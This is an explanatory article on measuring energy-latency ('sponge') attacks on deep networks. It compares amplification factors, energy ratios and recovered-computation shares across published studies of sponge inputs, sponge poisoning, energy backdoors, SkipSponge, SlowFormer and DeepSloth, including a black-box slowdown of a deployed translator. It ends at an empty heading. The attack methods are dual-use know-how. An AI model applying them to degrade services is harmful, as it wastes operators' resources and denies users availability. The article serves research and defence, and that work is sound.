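# Measuring energy-latency attacks on deep networks

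## What energy-latency attacks are and what can be measured

An energy-latency attack increases the computation, time or energy that a machine-learning model uses for inference, the stage at which a trained model processes new inputs. It targets availability, which computer security traditionally protects alongside confidentiality and integrity. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) described the first such attacks on neural networks and gave the field one of its names. A sponge example is an input made to increase the energy use or latency of the model that processes it. Other papers use the terms "latency attack" or "slowdown attack".

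Most research on adversarial inputs concerns integrity attacks, such as altering an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An energy-latency attack instead increases the energy or time a prediction takes, and may leave the label unchanged, often by design. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that an operator who monitors only the quality of predictions may therefore not notice the increase.

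A sponge example is a single well-formed request of ordinary size that triggers far more computation than other requests of that size. A conventional denial-of-service attack instead exhausts bandwidth, connection tables or server sockets, usually through volume. Operators respond to such attacks with rate limits and filters, but a sponge example passes a rate limit because it is only one request. Gu and colleagues consider the closest precedent to be older attacks that give a hash table or a regular-expression matcher the inputs it processes most slowly. Heavy computation on a very large input is not evidence of amplification, so the comparison has to be between inputs of the same visible size.

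### Why one input costs more than another

Energy-latency attacks are possible because the work a model does can vary with its input. Designers reduce the work needed for typical inputs, and an unusual input can remove that saving.

Many networks pass each unit's output, called its activation, through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero and compress zeros on their way to and from memory, so an input that produces fewer zeros takes more energy or time to process. The effect depends on the hardware, because ordinary GPU code generally multiplies the zeros anyway.

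Input-adaptive networks instead save computation by adjusting how much of the network runs for each input. Some have early exits, where processing stops once an intermediate prediction is confident enough. Others skip layers, channels or image patches. An input that keeps confidence low, or prevents anything from being skipped, makes the network do the full computation.

Even without an attack, the amount of computation a text-generating model does varies from input to input. A translator or speech recogniser produces one token (a word or a fragment of one) per decoder step until it produces an end marker, so the length of the output largely determines the energy and time used. The number of input tokens can also vary between words of the same length. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which a common English vocabulary splits into four tokens. With one letter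 mistyped, the word still has 16 characters but becomes seven tokens.

Finally, the work done in a later stage may increase with the amount of output from an earlier one. An object detector proposes many candidate boxes, then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which compares boxes and removes those that overlap. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, so an image that yields thousands of spurious candidates slows this stage even if the network before it takes no longer than usual.

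### From a count to a consequence

Researchers can measure an attack's damage at several points, starting with work count, then latency, energy, battery drain or emissions, and finally the effect on the system that depends on the model. Each step requires information that the previous measurement does not contain.

A work count records the internal operations or objects that drive energy use and latency, such as non-zero activations, decoder steps or candidate boxes. The most general is FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations a model performs on an input, though many people also read the abbreviation as operations per second, which is a speed. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a 2025 survey of the field by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, uses both meanings in the same section. Work counts don't depend on how warm or busy the machine is, but they miss the energy and time used by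 anything they don't count. In the hardware model that Shumailov and colleagues used, a floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules, while fetching a 32-bit value from main memory uses 1,950 picojoules, about 527 times as much. Two inputs with equal FLOPs can therefore use different amounts of energy if the model moves more data for one of them.

Latency is the time from input to answer. Inferring it from a work count means assuming that the counted work determines that time. Gu and colleagues warn that data movement, the overhead of launching routines on a GPU, or the way a server groups requests can affect latency more than the counted work does. Latency measured from outside a service also includes network delay and the server's own response time.

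Energy is power multiplied by time, E = P × t. It is measured in joules, and power in watts, or joules per second. Power has a static part, which a chip draws even when idle, and a dynamic part, α × C × V² × f, where α is the share of the circuitry that is active, C its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Sponge examples mainly raise α and t. Because power varies, time alone is not an adequate stand-in for energy. In the main language experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, the factor by which GPU energy rose was 1.11 to 1.66 times the factor for GPU time. A chip that overheats lowers its frequency and takes longer over the task, and in their observations it used more energy overall.

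The same equation can expose errors in published figures. *Sponge Examples* labels one set of GPU times in milliseconds. In that set, an ordinary translation uses 28.4 joules in 0.27 milliseconds, which would mean a draw of about 105 kilowatts from a card with a limit of 250 watts. If the times are in seconds, the draw is a plausible 105 watts.

A count can also be converted directly to energy if the hardware is known. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) does this for spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It converts attack results into energy per inference on one chip, Loihi-1, so its figures apply to that chip.

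Converting energy into battery drain or emissions depends on circumstances outside the model. Battery drain depends on the battery's capacity, what else the device is powering, and how often the attack runs. Emissions are energy multiplied by carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules). In the main GPU experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, the translation that used the most energy took 877 joules, or about 0.00024 kilowatt-hours, so any claim about emissions depends on an assumed number of attacked requests. It also depends on what the meter covered, because a GPU reading leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling.

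Gu and colleagues find that most studies leave out the last step, to the effect on a system. If one stage takes 10 of the 100 milliseconds a system needs to respond, a tenfold slowdown of that stage raises the total to 190 milliseconds, a factor of 1.9. Whether this matters depends on the slack before a deadline, any timeout that cuts the work short, whether delays accumulate from one input to the next, and what the system does when an answer comes late. A small slowdown of a model in one system can therefore do more harm than a large one in another.

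### Amplification factors and percentages

Authors usually summarise an attack as a ratio. The amplification factor is the value of a metric under attack divided by its value without the attack:

amplification factor = value under attack ÷ benign baseline

The benign baseline is the number of decoder steps, latency or energy measured on normal inputs, and the choice of those inputs can change the result considerably. The same attack increases decoder steps, latency and energy by different factors, so a figure such as "30×" is incomplete without its metric.

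Some papers report percentage increases instead. An increase of p per cent corresponds to a factor of 1 + p/100, so an increase of 3,153% is a factor of about 32.5. Forgetting to add the 1 makes little difference at that size, but it matters for smaller effects. A 200% increase is a tripling, though a careless reader may take it for a doubling. Neither form shows the absolute size. A rise from 1 to 10 milliseconds and a rise from 1 to 10 seconds are both increases by a factor of 10, but only the second is likely to bother a person waiting for an answer.

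### The first measurements

*Sponge Examples*, accepted for the 2021 IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy, started from the observation that a network can use very different amounts of energy or time on inputs of the same size. Shumailov and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the whole model, one who can only send queries and measure the response, and one who has neither kind of access and must reuse inputs found on another model. Their main search method was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombined the tenth of a pool of inputs that used the most energy or time. For images they also used a method that follows the model's gradients.

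They took energy readings from the built-in counters of an Intel Xeon processor and from NVIDIA's management library on a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card. The third platform was a simulator of a custom accelerator that skips zeros. It counted operations and memory accesses and assigned each a fixed energy, but could not give accurate timings. The table shows some of their amplification factors for the attacker who knows the model.

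| Task and input size | Energy, simulated accelerator | Energy, GPU | Time, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammaticality (CoLA), 30 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC), 50 | 14.22 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
| English–French translation, 15 | 4.74 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| English–German translation (2018 model), 15 | 30.55 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
| Classifying images (ResNet-18) | 1.03 | no reliable reading | no reliable reading |

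Later papers quote a factor of about 30, which is the upper end of a wide range. Of the 13 combinations of language task and input size, four had a GPU energy factor above 25 and six stayed below 2.5. High factors occur on tasks where the attack can lengthen the internal representation or the output. The result also depends on the metric. On grammaticality, sponge inputs used 28% more GPU energy than natural ones but finished 18% sooner. On pronouns, the damage measured in the simulator was about half that measured on the GPU.

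Part of the effect needs no optimisation. On the longest pronoun inputs, random strings already used 13.5 times as much GPU energy as natural text, and optimisation only doubled that. On English–German translation, random strings used just 1.36 times as much, and optimisation accounted for nearly all of the increase. Inputs optimised on one model achieved factors of roughly 1.6 to 3.3 on another.

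Some of the variation in these factors came from the denominator, the average energy used on natural inputs. In two experiments on one English–German translator, the sponge inputs used almost the same simulated energy, 48,446 and 48,447 millijoules, but the factors were 30.8 and 35.6 because the natural sentences used different amounts of energy on average. Hardware also causes variation. Shumailov and colleagues sometimes saw energy and latency differ by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations.

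Vision models were much harder to slow down. They usually receive images scaled to a fixed size, so the zeros are the main thing an attacker can change, and the sponge images raised simulated energy by only 1 to 3% over natural photographs. GPU readings varied by more than 15%, enough to hide an effect of that size. On a CPU, the team found a 1.5% difference for MobileNet, a small network for mobile devices, but only by comparing distributions over many runs.

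Later work has changed this picture less than it appears to. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) showed that much simpler images match the optimised ones. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack into training and reported that it could almost completely cancel the benefit of the accelerator. But when Brachemi Meftah and colleagues compared several such attacks on two image classifiers in 2025, none raised average energy by more than about 3%. These two findings need not conflict, because skipping zeros saved only about 13% of ResNet-18's energy in the 2025 tests. An attack that cancelled the entire saving would therefore raise consumption by only about 15%.

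In the best-known result in *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov and colleagues sent 50-character texts to Microsoft's Azure translator and used response time to guide their search for slower inputs. They repeated the attack four times. Response time rose from about 1 millisecond to a maximum of 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, and some of the translations were thousands of characters long. This is good evidence that some short inputs made a deployed system do far more computation, but the factor of 6,000 is a weaker measurement. It compares the slowest response under attack with the average for natural text, when the slowest natural response would have been a fairer baseline, and a baseline of 1 millisecond inflates any ratio. Nobody outside Microsoft could measure the energy used. *Sponge Examples* suggests that it also rose by a factor in the thousands, but this extrapolates from the researchers'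 own hardware.

### Results without a common unit

Many more attacks have since appeared, and most come with a metric suited to their target. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list general measures, such as energy, latency, memory and battery discharge rate, and specialised ones, such as the increase in decoder calls or the share of operations that an efficient network normally skips but an attack forces it to carry out. Each is useful for a different purpose. For example, a specialist in early-exit networks wants to know how much of the saving from exiting early has been lost, which a reading in joules from a single device would not show.

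Differences in metrics make it hard to tell which attack does more damage. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, noting that most metrics are application-specific, which hinders a unified comparison in tangible terms such as energy consumption, greenhouse gas emissions or latency. They limited their own experiments to attacks that reduce the number of zeros, partly because differences in method and metric made it too difficult to compare a wider range directly.

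In September 2026, Gu and colleagues still described reported results as "often incomparable". They defined a generic amplification factor but left each paper's figures in their original units, because the papers' definitions and experimental settings differed too much to convert the figures afterwards.

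## Activation density in image classifiers

Image classifiers are a useful place to start comparing measurements because several research groups have attacked similar networks, measured activation density (the share of a network's activations that are not zero) and expressed energy use as the same ratio. Their results still range from a 25% fall in energy use to a 57% rise. Much of the variation among the increases depends on how many zeros each network produced before the attack, but two results for the same network and dataset differ by more than this can explain.

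### How a network produces zeros and hardware skips them

In the classifiers these studies use, most zeros come from a repeated sequence of three operations. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and computes a weighted sum at each position. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales those sums using constants fixed after training. ReLU then replaces the negative values with zero, so −1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 2.0 become 0, 0.3, 0 and 2.0, with a density of 0.5.

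The next layer multiplies each of these values by many weights and adds up the products. Zeros add nothing to the sum, so a sparsity-aware accelerator detects them and doesn't send them to its multipliers. Cinà and colleagues cite 2016 work by Albericio and colleagues, who found that on average 44% of the operations in the networks they examined involved a zero. The accelerator they designed to skip these operations raised throughput by a factor of 1.37.

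An ordinary GPU is fast because it applies one instruction to many numbers at once. The positions of zero activations change with every image, and finding and skipping them usually takes longer than multiplying them. Some GPUs do exploit zeros among the weights, which stay the same for every input. NVIDIA's A100, for example, can speed up multiplication by a matrix in which two of every four weights are zero, but an attacker who controls only the image cannot change the weights. Software can also skip zero activations on some CPUs, but the results below mainly concern specialised hardware.

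### Density and energy ratio

Post-ReLU density is the number of non-zero ReLU outputs divided by the number of all ReLU outputs. Overall density is the same fraction across the activations of every layer. It is higher, because a convolution seldom produces an exact zero. The energy ratio compares two energy totals for the same input:

energy ratio = energy with zero-skipping ÷ energy without zero-skipping

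A ratio of 0.75 means that skipping saves a quarter of the energy. The ratio cannot exceed 1, where skipping saves nothing.

Cinà and colleagues obtained this ratio from the accelerator simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built, but did not examine the simulator's assumptions in their main text. Agreement between papers that share a simulator is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two physical chips would be.

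Energy use rises more slowly than post-ReLU density. In the 2025 tests by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, about 41% of ResNet-18's ReLU outputs were zero on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but skipping them saved only 13.4% of the energy. Most activations were nonzero (overall density was 0.883), and skipping a zero activation removes only part of the work. Across their ResNet-18 results, when post-ReLU density rose by one percentage point, the energy ratio generally rose by about a third of a point.

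For MobileNet-V2, post-ReLU density does not reliably predict energy use. On Tiny ImageNet, images from the genetic algorithm raised the model's post-ReLU density from 0.628 to 0.645, but average energy fell from 82.34 to 81.97 millijoules. Zeros in different layers save different amounts of work, so an attack can remove many zeros that save little work while adding a few that save a lot. Reporting only post-ReLU density may therefore suggest the wrong direction for the energy change.

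Anyone reusing the published densities should also check them against the energy figures. For sponge poisoning of ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the survey gives a post-ReLU density of 0.675 and an energy ratio of 87.54%. The other ResNet-18 results suggest a density nearer 0.615, so 0.675 is probably a misprint. One MobileNet-V2 entry has a minimum density (0.696) higher than its maximum (0.660).

### Why flat images are dense

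*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) explained how sponge images reduce the number of zero activations. Müller and Quiring noticed that the images produced by both methods in *Sponge Examples* had large areas of uniform colour. So did the photographs that produced the densest activations in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

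A convolution's weights respond to a pattern, such as an edge. A flat area contains no pattern, so its weighted sums cluster near zero, while a detailed picture produces sums spread widely on both sides. Batch normalisation then converts each sum x into

γ × (x − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are a mean and variance estimated during training, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. When γ is positive, the result is positive if x exceeds the threshold

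θ = μ − β × √(σ² + ε) ÷ γ

Müller and Quiring found that the threshold θ was more often negative than positive in common networks such as ResNet. When θ is negative, a narrow cluster of sums around zero can lie entirely above it and pass through ReLU intact, while part of a wide spread falls below it and becomes zero.

On ResNet-18, ordinary ImageNet photographs had an average post-ReLU density of 0.592. Images optimised with a genetic algorithm reached 0.668, and those optimised with L-BFGS, a gradient-based method, reached 0.672. Generated images with almost no variation between pixels reached 0.710. The 100 densest of the 50,000 ordinary photographs averaged 0.680, so an attacker could have matched the optimised images by choosing existing pictures. The order changed on other networks, such as ResNet-101, where the genetic algorithm reached 0.584, the nearly uniform images 0.580 and the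 selected photographs 0.555.

Here also, the measured effect of an attack depends on the benign baseline. Random noise gave a density of only 0.495 on ResNet-18, and the genetic algorithm raised density by 35% over noise but 13% over photographs. Photographs are the better baseline for a classifier that normally receives them.

Müller and Quiring also rebuilt the two older attacks and compared their densities with the published ones. Averaged over the seven networks, the difference was 0.038 for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 for L-BFGS. They considered this small, but 0.038 is half the amount by which the genetic algorithm raised density on ResNet-18 compared with photographs (0.076).

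### Six attacks in the same setting

Their evaluation measured density but did not determine how much energy the extra activations would use. In 2025, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues estimated this for ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, each trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

Four of the six attacks tested act at inference time. Three of these generate artificial images: the genetic algorithm, L-BFGS and uniform inputs. The fourth, from *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, 2020), alters a real image to reduce the number of zero activations while trying to preserve its label. The other two attacks act during training. Sponge poisoning makes a model use more energy on every input, whereas an energy backdoor is meant to do so only when an image contains a particular trigger pattern.

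The table shows the change in average estimated energy relative to a normally trained model on ordinary test images, calculated from the published millijoule figures. The last row shows the increase if the accelerator could skip nothing.

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | +0.1% | −5.3% | −0.6% | −4.0% |
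| Genetic algorithm | +1.3% | +1.7% | −0.1% | −0.4% |
| Uniform inputs | +2.2% | +3.1% | −1.3% | +0.5% |
| Sparsity attack | +0.2% | +0.1% | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| Sponge poisoning | +0.6% | +0.9% | +1.0% | +2.4% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | +0.8% | +2.5% | +2.1% | +3.1% |
| Ceiling | +15.5% | +15.2% | +22.8% | +23.9% |

Uniform inputs raised ResNet-18's post-ReLU density on CIFAR-10 by 9%, from 0.588 to 0.643, but raised energy use by only 2.2%, from 50.57 to 51.66 millijoules. Some ordinary images came close to this energy increase without any attack. The CIFAR-10 test image that used the most energy had an energy ratio of 88.30%, against an average of 86.59%, so it used about 2.0% more energy than the average image.

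In six of the 12 results for generated images, average energy was lower than on ordinary pictures. The clearest case was L-BFGS on Tiny ImageNet, which reduced ResNet-18's energy from 50.86 to 48.14 millijoules. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's sensitivity to its starting point. Its objective may also have contributed, because L-BFGS, as Müller and Quiring describe it, maximises the size of the activations, which can increase without any zero activation becoming nonzero. Cinà and colleagues had the same problem when they used this objective during training. In most of their tests, the poisoned model used less energy than the clean one, in one case 25% less.

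te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) reported in *The SkipSponge Attack* that they could not reproduce the original sponge-example results on vision models. The original increase in simulated energy was only 1 to 3%, and the 2025 experiment found both increases and decreases of about that size with the same methods. It is therefore doubtful that sponge images reliably raise a classifier's energy use, even on hardware that skips zeros.

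The sparsity attack keeps images recognisable to a person but reduces the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.49% to 80.24% while its energy use rose by 0.2%. MobileNet-V2's accuracy fell from 94.35% to 21.39% while its energy use rose by 0.8%. An operator would probably notice the wrong predictions long before the extra energy use.

The extra energy used by a backdoored model can reasonably be measured against a normally trained model or against the backdoored model's own energy use on ordinary images. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, trained a model to produce few zeros when a trigger was present and otherwise to behave normally. In the survey's ResNet-18 results on Tiny ImageNet, the backdoored model used 2.5% more energy on trigger images than a normally trained model used on ordinary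 images. It also used 1.2% more on ordinary images, so the trigger itself added only 1.3%. The 2.5% is the total increase in the owner's energy use, of which an attacker can switch only the 1.3% on and off. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell from 72.90% to 68.02%, which might lead a careful buyer to reject the model.

### The ceiling and sponge poisoning

The ceiling for any attack on zero-skipping follows from the energy ratio. If a network's normal ratio is r, an attack that removes every saving raises the ratio to 1, so the largest possible amplification factor is

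ceiling = 1 ÷ r

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, r is 0.8659 and the ceiling is 1.155, so no attack could increase the network's energy use on this accelerator by more than 15.5%. Without skipping, the network would use 50.57 ÷ 0.8659 = 58.40 millijoules. An attack could therefore add at most 7.83 millijoules. Uniform inputs added 1.09, or 14% of that.

Sponge poisoning produced much larger factors in the 2022 experiments by Cinà and colleagues. During training, they rewarded the network for having more non-zero activations, but only on 5% or 15% of the training samples. A count of non-zero values changes in jumps, so they used a smooth approximation that training could optimise. Each activation a contributes a² ÷ (a² + s), where s is a small constant. This is zero when a is zero and close to 1 when a² is much larger than s.

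The following table compares four of their results with two from the 2025 experiment. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, CelebA contains images of celebrity faces, and VGG16 is a larger classifier than ResNet-18. The final column, calculated from the ratios, shows the share of the accelerator's original saving that the attack removed.

| Experiment | Ratio before | Ratio after | Amplification factor | Ceiling | Saving removed |
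|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 69% |
| 2022: ResNet-18, GTSRB | 0.767 | 0.967 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 86% |
| 2022: ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.673 | 0.978 | 1.46 | 1.49 | 93% |
| 2022: VGG16, CelebA | 0.627 | 0.984 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 96% |
| 2025: ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.866 | 0.871 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 4% |
| 2025: MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 0.807 | 0.826 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 10% |

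Baseline sparsity explains much of the variation within the 2022 results. Poisoning removed fairly similar shares of the energy saving, 86% on GTSRB and 96% on VGG16 with CelebA, but it increased energy use by 26% and 57% respectively because the VGG16 model had a larger saving to begin with. A network with many zero activations uses less energy, so an attacker can increase its energy use by a larger factor.

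But the ceiling cannot explain why the two experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had different results. If the 2025 attack had removed 69% of the available saving, as the 2022 attack did, energy would have risen by about 11% instead of 0.6%.

Differences in training may account for some of this. Cinà and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1, while the 2025 baseline used 0.001, and the clean models already had different energy ratios. The strength of the attack also matters. When Cinà and colleagues gave less weight to the reward for non-zero activations, the factor on this network fell from 1.23 to 1.12. Their stronger setting lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 90.9%, whereas accuracy in the 2025 experiment only fell from 94.49% to 94.41%. The smaller drop is consistent with a weaker attack but doesn't establish that there was one. Neither 1.23 nor 1.01 is a safe estimate of the effect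 of poisoning on a ResNet-18 until someone runs both versions with the same training procedure.

Te Lintelo and colleagues first described SkipSponge in 2024 and published it in a journal in September 2025. The attack changes the biases of a trained model, the constants a layer adds to its sums, so it needs no access to training. Raising a bias before a ReLU moves more values above zero. The attacker tests how much each change reduces accuracy and keeps the changes that best balance accuracy against activation density.

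The reported energy increases range from 1.4% to 13.1%, which puts them between most of the 2025 results and those for sponge poisoning. The severity of a 13.1% increase depends on the ceiling. It would remove about 85% of the saving from zero-skipping in a network with an energy ratio of 0.866, but about 39% in one with a ratio of 0.749. An amplification factor for this kind of attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the clean model's energy ratio.

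### Counting synaptic operations in spiking networks

Spiking networks depend even more directly on inactivity to save energy. A neuron in such a network adds up incoming pulses, called spikes, and sends its own spike only when the total crosses a threshold. On a chip designed for these networks, a neuron that doesn't spike triggers almost no work.

The usual measure of work in a spiking network is the number of synaptic operations, or SynOps. Each spike causes one operation at every connection leaving the neuron, so a spike from a neuron with 1,000 outgoing connections counts 100 times as much as one from a neuron with ten. Post-ReLU density does not weight activations by their number of connections. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy by multiplying the number of SynOps by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy per operation on Intel's Loihi-1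 chip. The estimate excludes the chip's idle power and any other energy not used for synaptic operations.

The attacks targeted three networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures from streams of binary events. One attack optimised a separate change for each input. It raised the number of synaptic operations (SynOps) by factors of 1.5 to 2.6 and preserved the predicted class on at least 98% of samples. The number of spikes rose by factors of 1.8 to 2.46, which differs from the increase in SynOps because neurons have different numbers of connections.

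The other attack applied one fixed pattern of changes to every input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos consider it the more realistic threat because it needs no optimisation while the device is running. It raised SynOps by factors of only 1.09 to 1.24.

The gesture network had the smallest of these factors, 1.09, but the largest absolute increase in energy, an estimated 808 microjoules per inference. It used about 9 millijoules on a clean input, so 9% more meant roughly 34 million additional synaptic operations. Across both attacks, the estimated increase ranged from 14 microjoules to 13.24 millijoules, a nearly 1,000-fold difference, although no amplification factor was above 2.6.

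The fixed pattern added about 0.8 millijoules to the spiking gesture network, and uniform inputs added about 1.1 millijoules to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These are increases of 9% and 2.2%, so the percentages alone would suggest that the attack on the spiking network was about four times as effective. The millijoule figures are estimates for different hardware, so they can be compared only to within an order of magnitude.

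## Recovered computation in input-adaptive networks

Zero-skipping needs special hardware, but an input-adaptive network skips whole layers or image regions in software, so an ordinary processor can benefit too. Papers on attacks against such networks usually report the share of the saved computation that the attack restores, which can give a very different impression from the increase in the number of operations. The same attack restored 99% of the saving in one network while increasing its operations by 24%, and 41% in another while multiplying its operations by more than five.

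### How these networks save computation

In a network with early exits, small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers make predictions that can end processing. An attacker looks for an image that makes every one of these classifiers spread its prediction evenly over the classes.

Other networks always reach the last layer but skip some of the earlier ones. A gate before each layer is set to 1 to run the layer or 0 to pass its input on unchanged. Some networks instead have a gate for each channel, so a layer can run with only some of its channels.

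A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a token, and compares the tokens with one another in every layer. Efficient versions drop tokens that contribute little. A-ViT adds up a score for each token across layers and drops the token when the total passes a threshold. ATS samples tokens according to how much they influence the classification. AdaViT places a small decision network before each block to choose which patches, attention heads (parallel comparisons within a layer) and blocks to use.

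Neural ODEs save computation by taking fewer steps on some inputs than on others. An ordinary residual network changes its internal state in a fixed series of steps, one per layer. A neural ODE describes the change with a differential equation and uses a numerical solver to compute it in steps. The blog post *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations and Adversarial Attacks* explains that an adaptive solver varies its step size with the complexity of the dynamics and evaluates the network several times per step. An input that forces small steps therefore requires more evaluations and takes longer.

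### The recovered share

Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *SlowFormer*, attacked the three token-dropping transformers with a patch pasted into the corner of every image. They measured the result as

Attack Success = (FLOPs under attack − FLOPs of the efficient model) ÷ (FLOPs of the full model − FLOPs of the efficient model)

This is the recovered share: 0% means that the attack changed nothing, and 100% that the network did as much work as the version without token-dropping. As with zero-skipping, the rise in cost also depends on how much the network had saved. If s is the share of operations saved and R the recovered share, then

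amplification factor = 1 + R × s ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose R is 100%. The operation count rises from 80% to 100% of the full count, a factor of 1.25, if the network had saved 20% of its operations, and from 40% to 100%, a factor of 2.5, if it had saved 60%. The recovered share equals the percentage increase in operations only when the network had saved exactly half.

The table shows some of Navaneet and colleagues' results, in billions of operations per image (GFLOPs), and amplification factors calculated from them.

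| Network and dataset | Full | Efficient | Under attack | Recovered share | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT-Tiny, ImageNet | 1.26 | 0.87 | 1.26 | 100% | 1.45 |
| A-ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 1.26 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 41% | 5.3 |
| A-ViT-Small, ImageNet | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 99% | 1.24 |
| ATS-Small, ImageNet | 4.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 60% | 1.29 |
| AdaViT-Small, ImageNet | 4.6 | 2.25 | 3.2 | 40% | 1.42 |

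Among the three small networks, a larger recovered share goes with a smaller amplification factor. On CIFAR-10, A-ViT-Tiny drops most tokens by the second layer and saves 91% of its operations, so restoring less than half of those operations is enough to multiply the operation count by five. The two attacks on A-ViT-Tiny added similar amounts of computation per image, 0.39 GFLOPs on ImageNet and 0.47 on CIFAR-10.

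The denominator assumes that an attack could make the efficient network do all the work of the full one. Navaneet and colleagues tested this for AdaViT by letting the patch cover the entire image, and reached 4.18 GFLOPs rather than the full model's 4.6. Measured against 4.18, the recovered share rises from 40% to 49%. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) still gives the figure based on 4.6. The full model's computation may also be too low as an upper limit, because an adaptive network that runs everything must also run its gates or decision networks. Gu and colleagues note that sustained attacks can sometimes make an adaptive system use more resources than the corresponding static model.

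The recovered share can also be negative. When Navaneet and colleagues trained a patch only to cause wrong answers, the smallest ATS network's computation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 GFLOPs, a recovered share of −50%. They suggest that the patch's tokens became so important to the classification that the network dropped more of the other tokens. Attacks on accuracy can therefore reduce an adaptive network's computation, so an operator cannot use wrong predictions as a sign that computation is rising.

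An attack that increases computation can also leave most predictions intact. On ImageNet, the patch that restored all the computation A-ViT-Tiny had saved cut its accuracy from 71.4% to 4.7%. Navaneet and colleagues trained another patch to preserve the predictions, and it restored 92% of the saved computation with accuracy at 68.5%. Patch size had a larger effect on how much computation the attack restored. A patch covering 8% of the image restored 100%, one covering 2% restored 90%, and one covering 0.5% restored 27%.

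The 2026 survey applies the same measure to *DeSparsify*, an attack on token-dropping transformers that can optimise a separate change for each image. In many cases, DeSparsify recovered slightly more computation than SlowFormer's patch. The comparison is useful because both attacks target the same token-dropping methods, but the underlying transformers differed (DeiT-S and ViT-S), and an attacker who can alter each image individually has an easier task.

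### Early-exit efficacy

Four years before SlowFormer, *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure for networks with early exits. Its attack, DeepSloth, changes each image slightly so that the intermediate classifiers become less confident. To compare the attack's effect across networks, the paper plots a curve for each network of the fraction of test images that have exited by the time it has used a given fraction of its full computation. The proposed measure, early-exit efficacy, is the area under this curve. It is close to 1 if nearly all images exit very early and 0 if none exits before the end.

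The area has a simple interpretation. If half the images exit at 20% of the full cost and the rest run to the end, the curve stays at 0.5 from 0.2 to 1, which gives an area of 0.4. The average image uses 60% of the full cost, so the area equals the average saving. Efficacy is thus an estimate of s, and the percentage by which an attack reduces it is the recovered share under another name. The reduction of 90–100% that Hong and colleagues report can therefore stand beside SlowFormer's percentages, and efficacy also yields an approximate amplification factor:

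amplification factor ≈ (1 − efficacy under attack) ÷ (1 − efficacy before)

The next table applies this to four of their results. MSDNet is designed for early exits, and the VGG16 network is an ordinary classifier with exits added.

| Network and dataset | Efficacy before | Efficacy under attack | Recovered share | Approximate amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 93% | 8.5 |
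| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 91% | 2.6 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.3 |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 100% | 1.6 |

The recovered shares are all above 90%, while the factors range from 1.6 to 8.5. The factors depend partly on the confidence thresholds the network's owner chooses. The networks in the table had thresholds that reduced their accuracy by at most 5%. With a limit of 15%, more Tiny ImageNet pictures left VGG16 early, its efficacy before the attack rose to 0.51, and the factor rose from 1.6 to about 2.0.

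A defence can improve the ratio by increasing the computation used on ordinary inputs. Hong and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. A standard version raised the VGG16 network's efficacy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.01 to 0.33 and lowered the approximate factor from 4.3 to 1.7. But it also lowered efficacy on clean images from 0.77 to 0.61, so an ordinary image used about 70% more computation than before. Accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 72%. If attacks were rare, the defended network would use more computation in total, despite its better ratio.

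DeepSloth's strongest results require a separate change for each image. A single change applied to all images reduced efficacy by only 3–21%, compared with up to 3% for random noise of the same strength.

### The edge-cloud test

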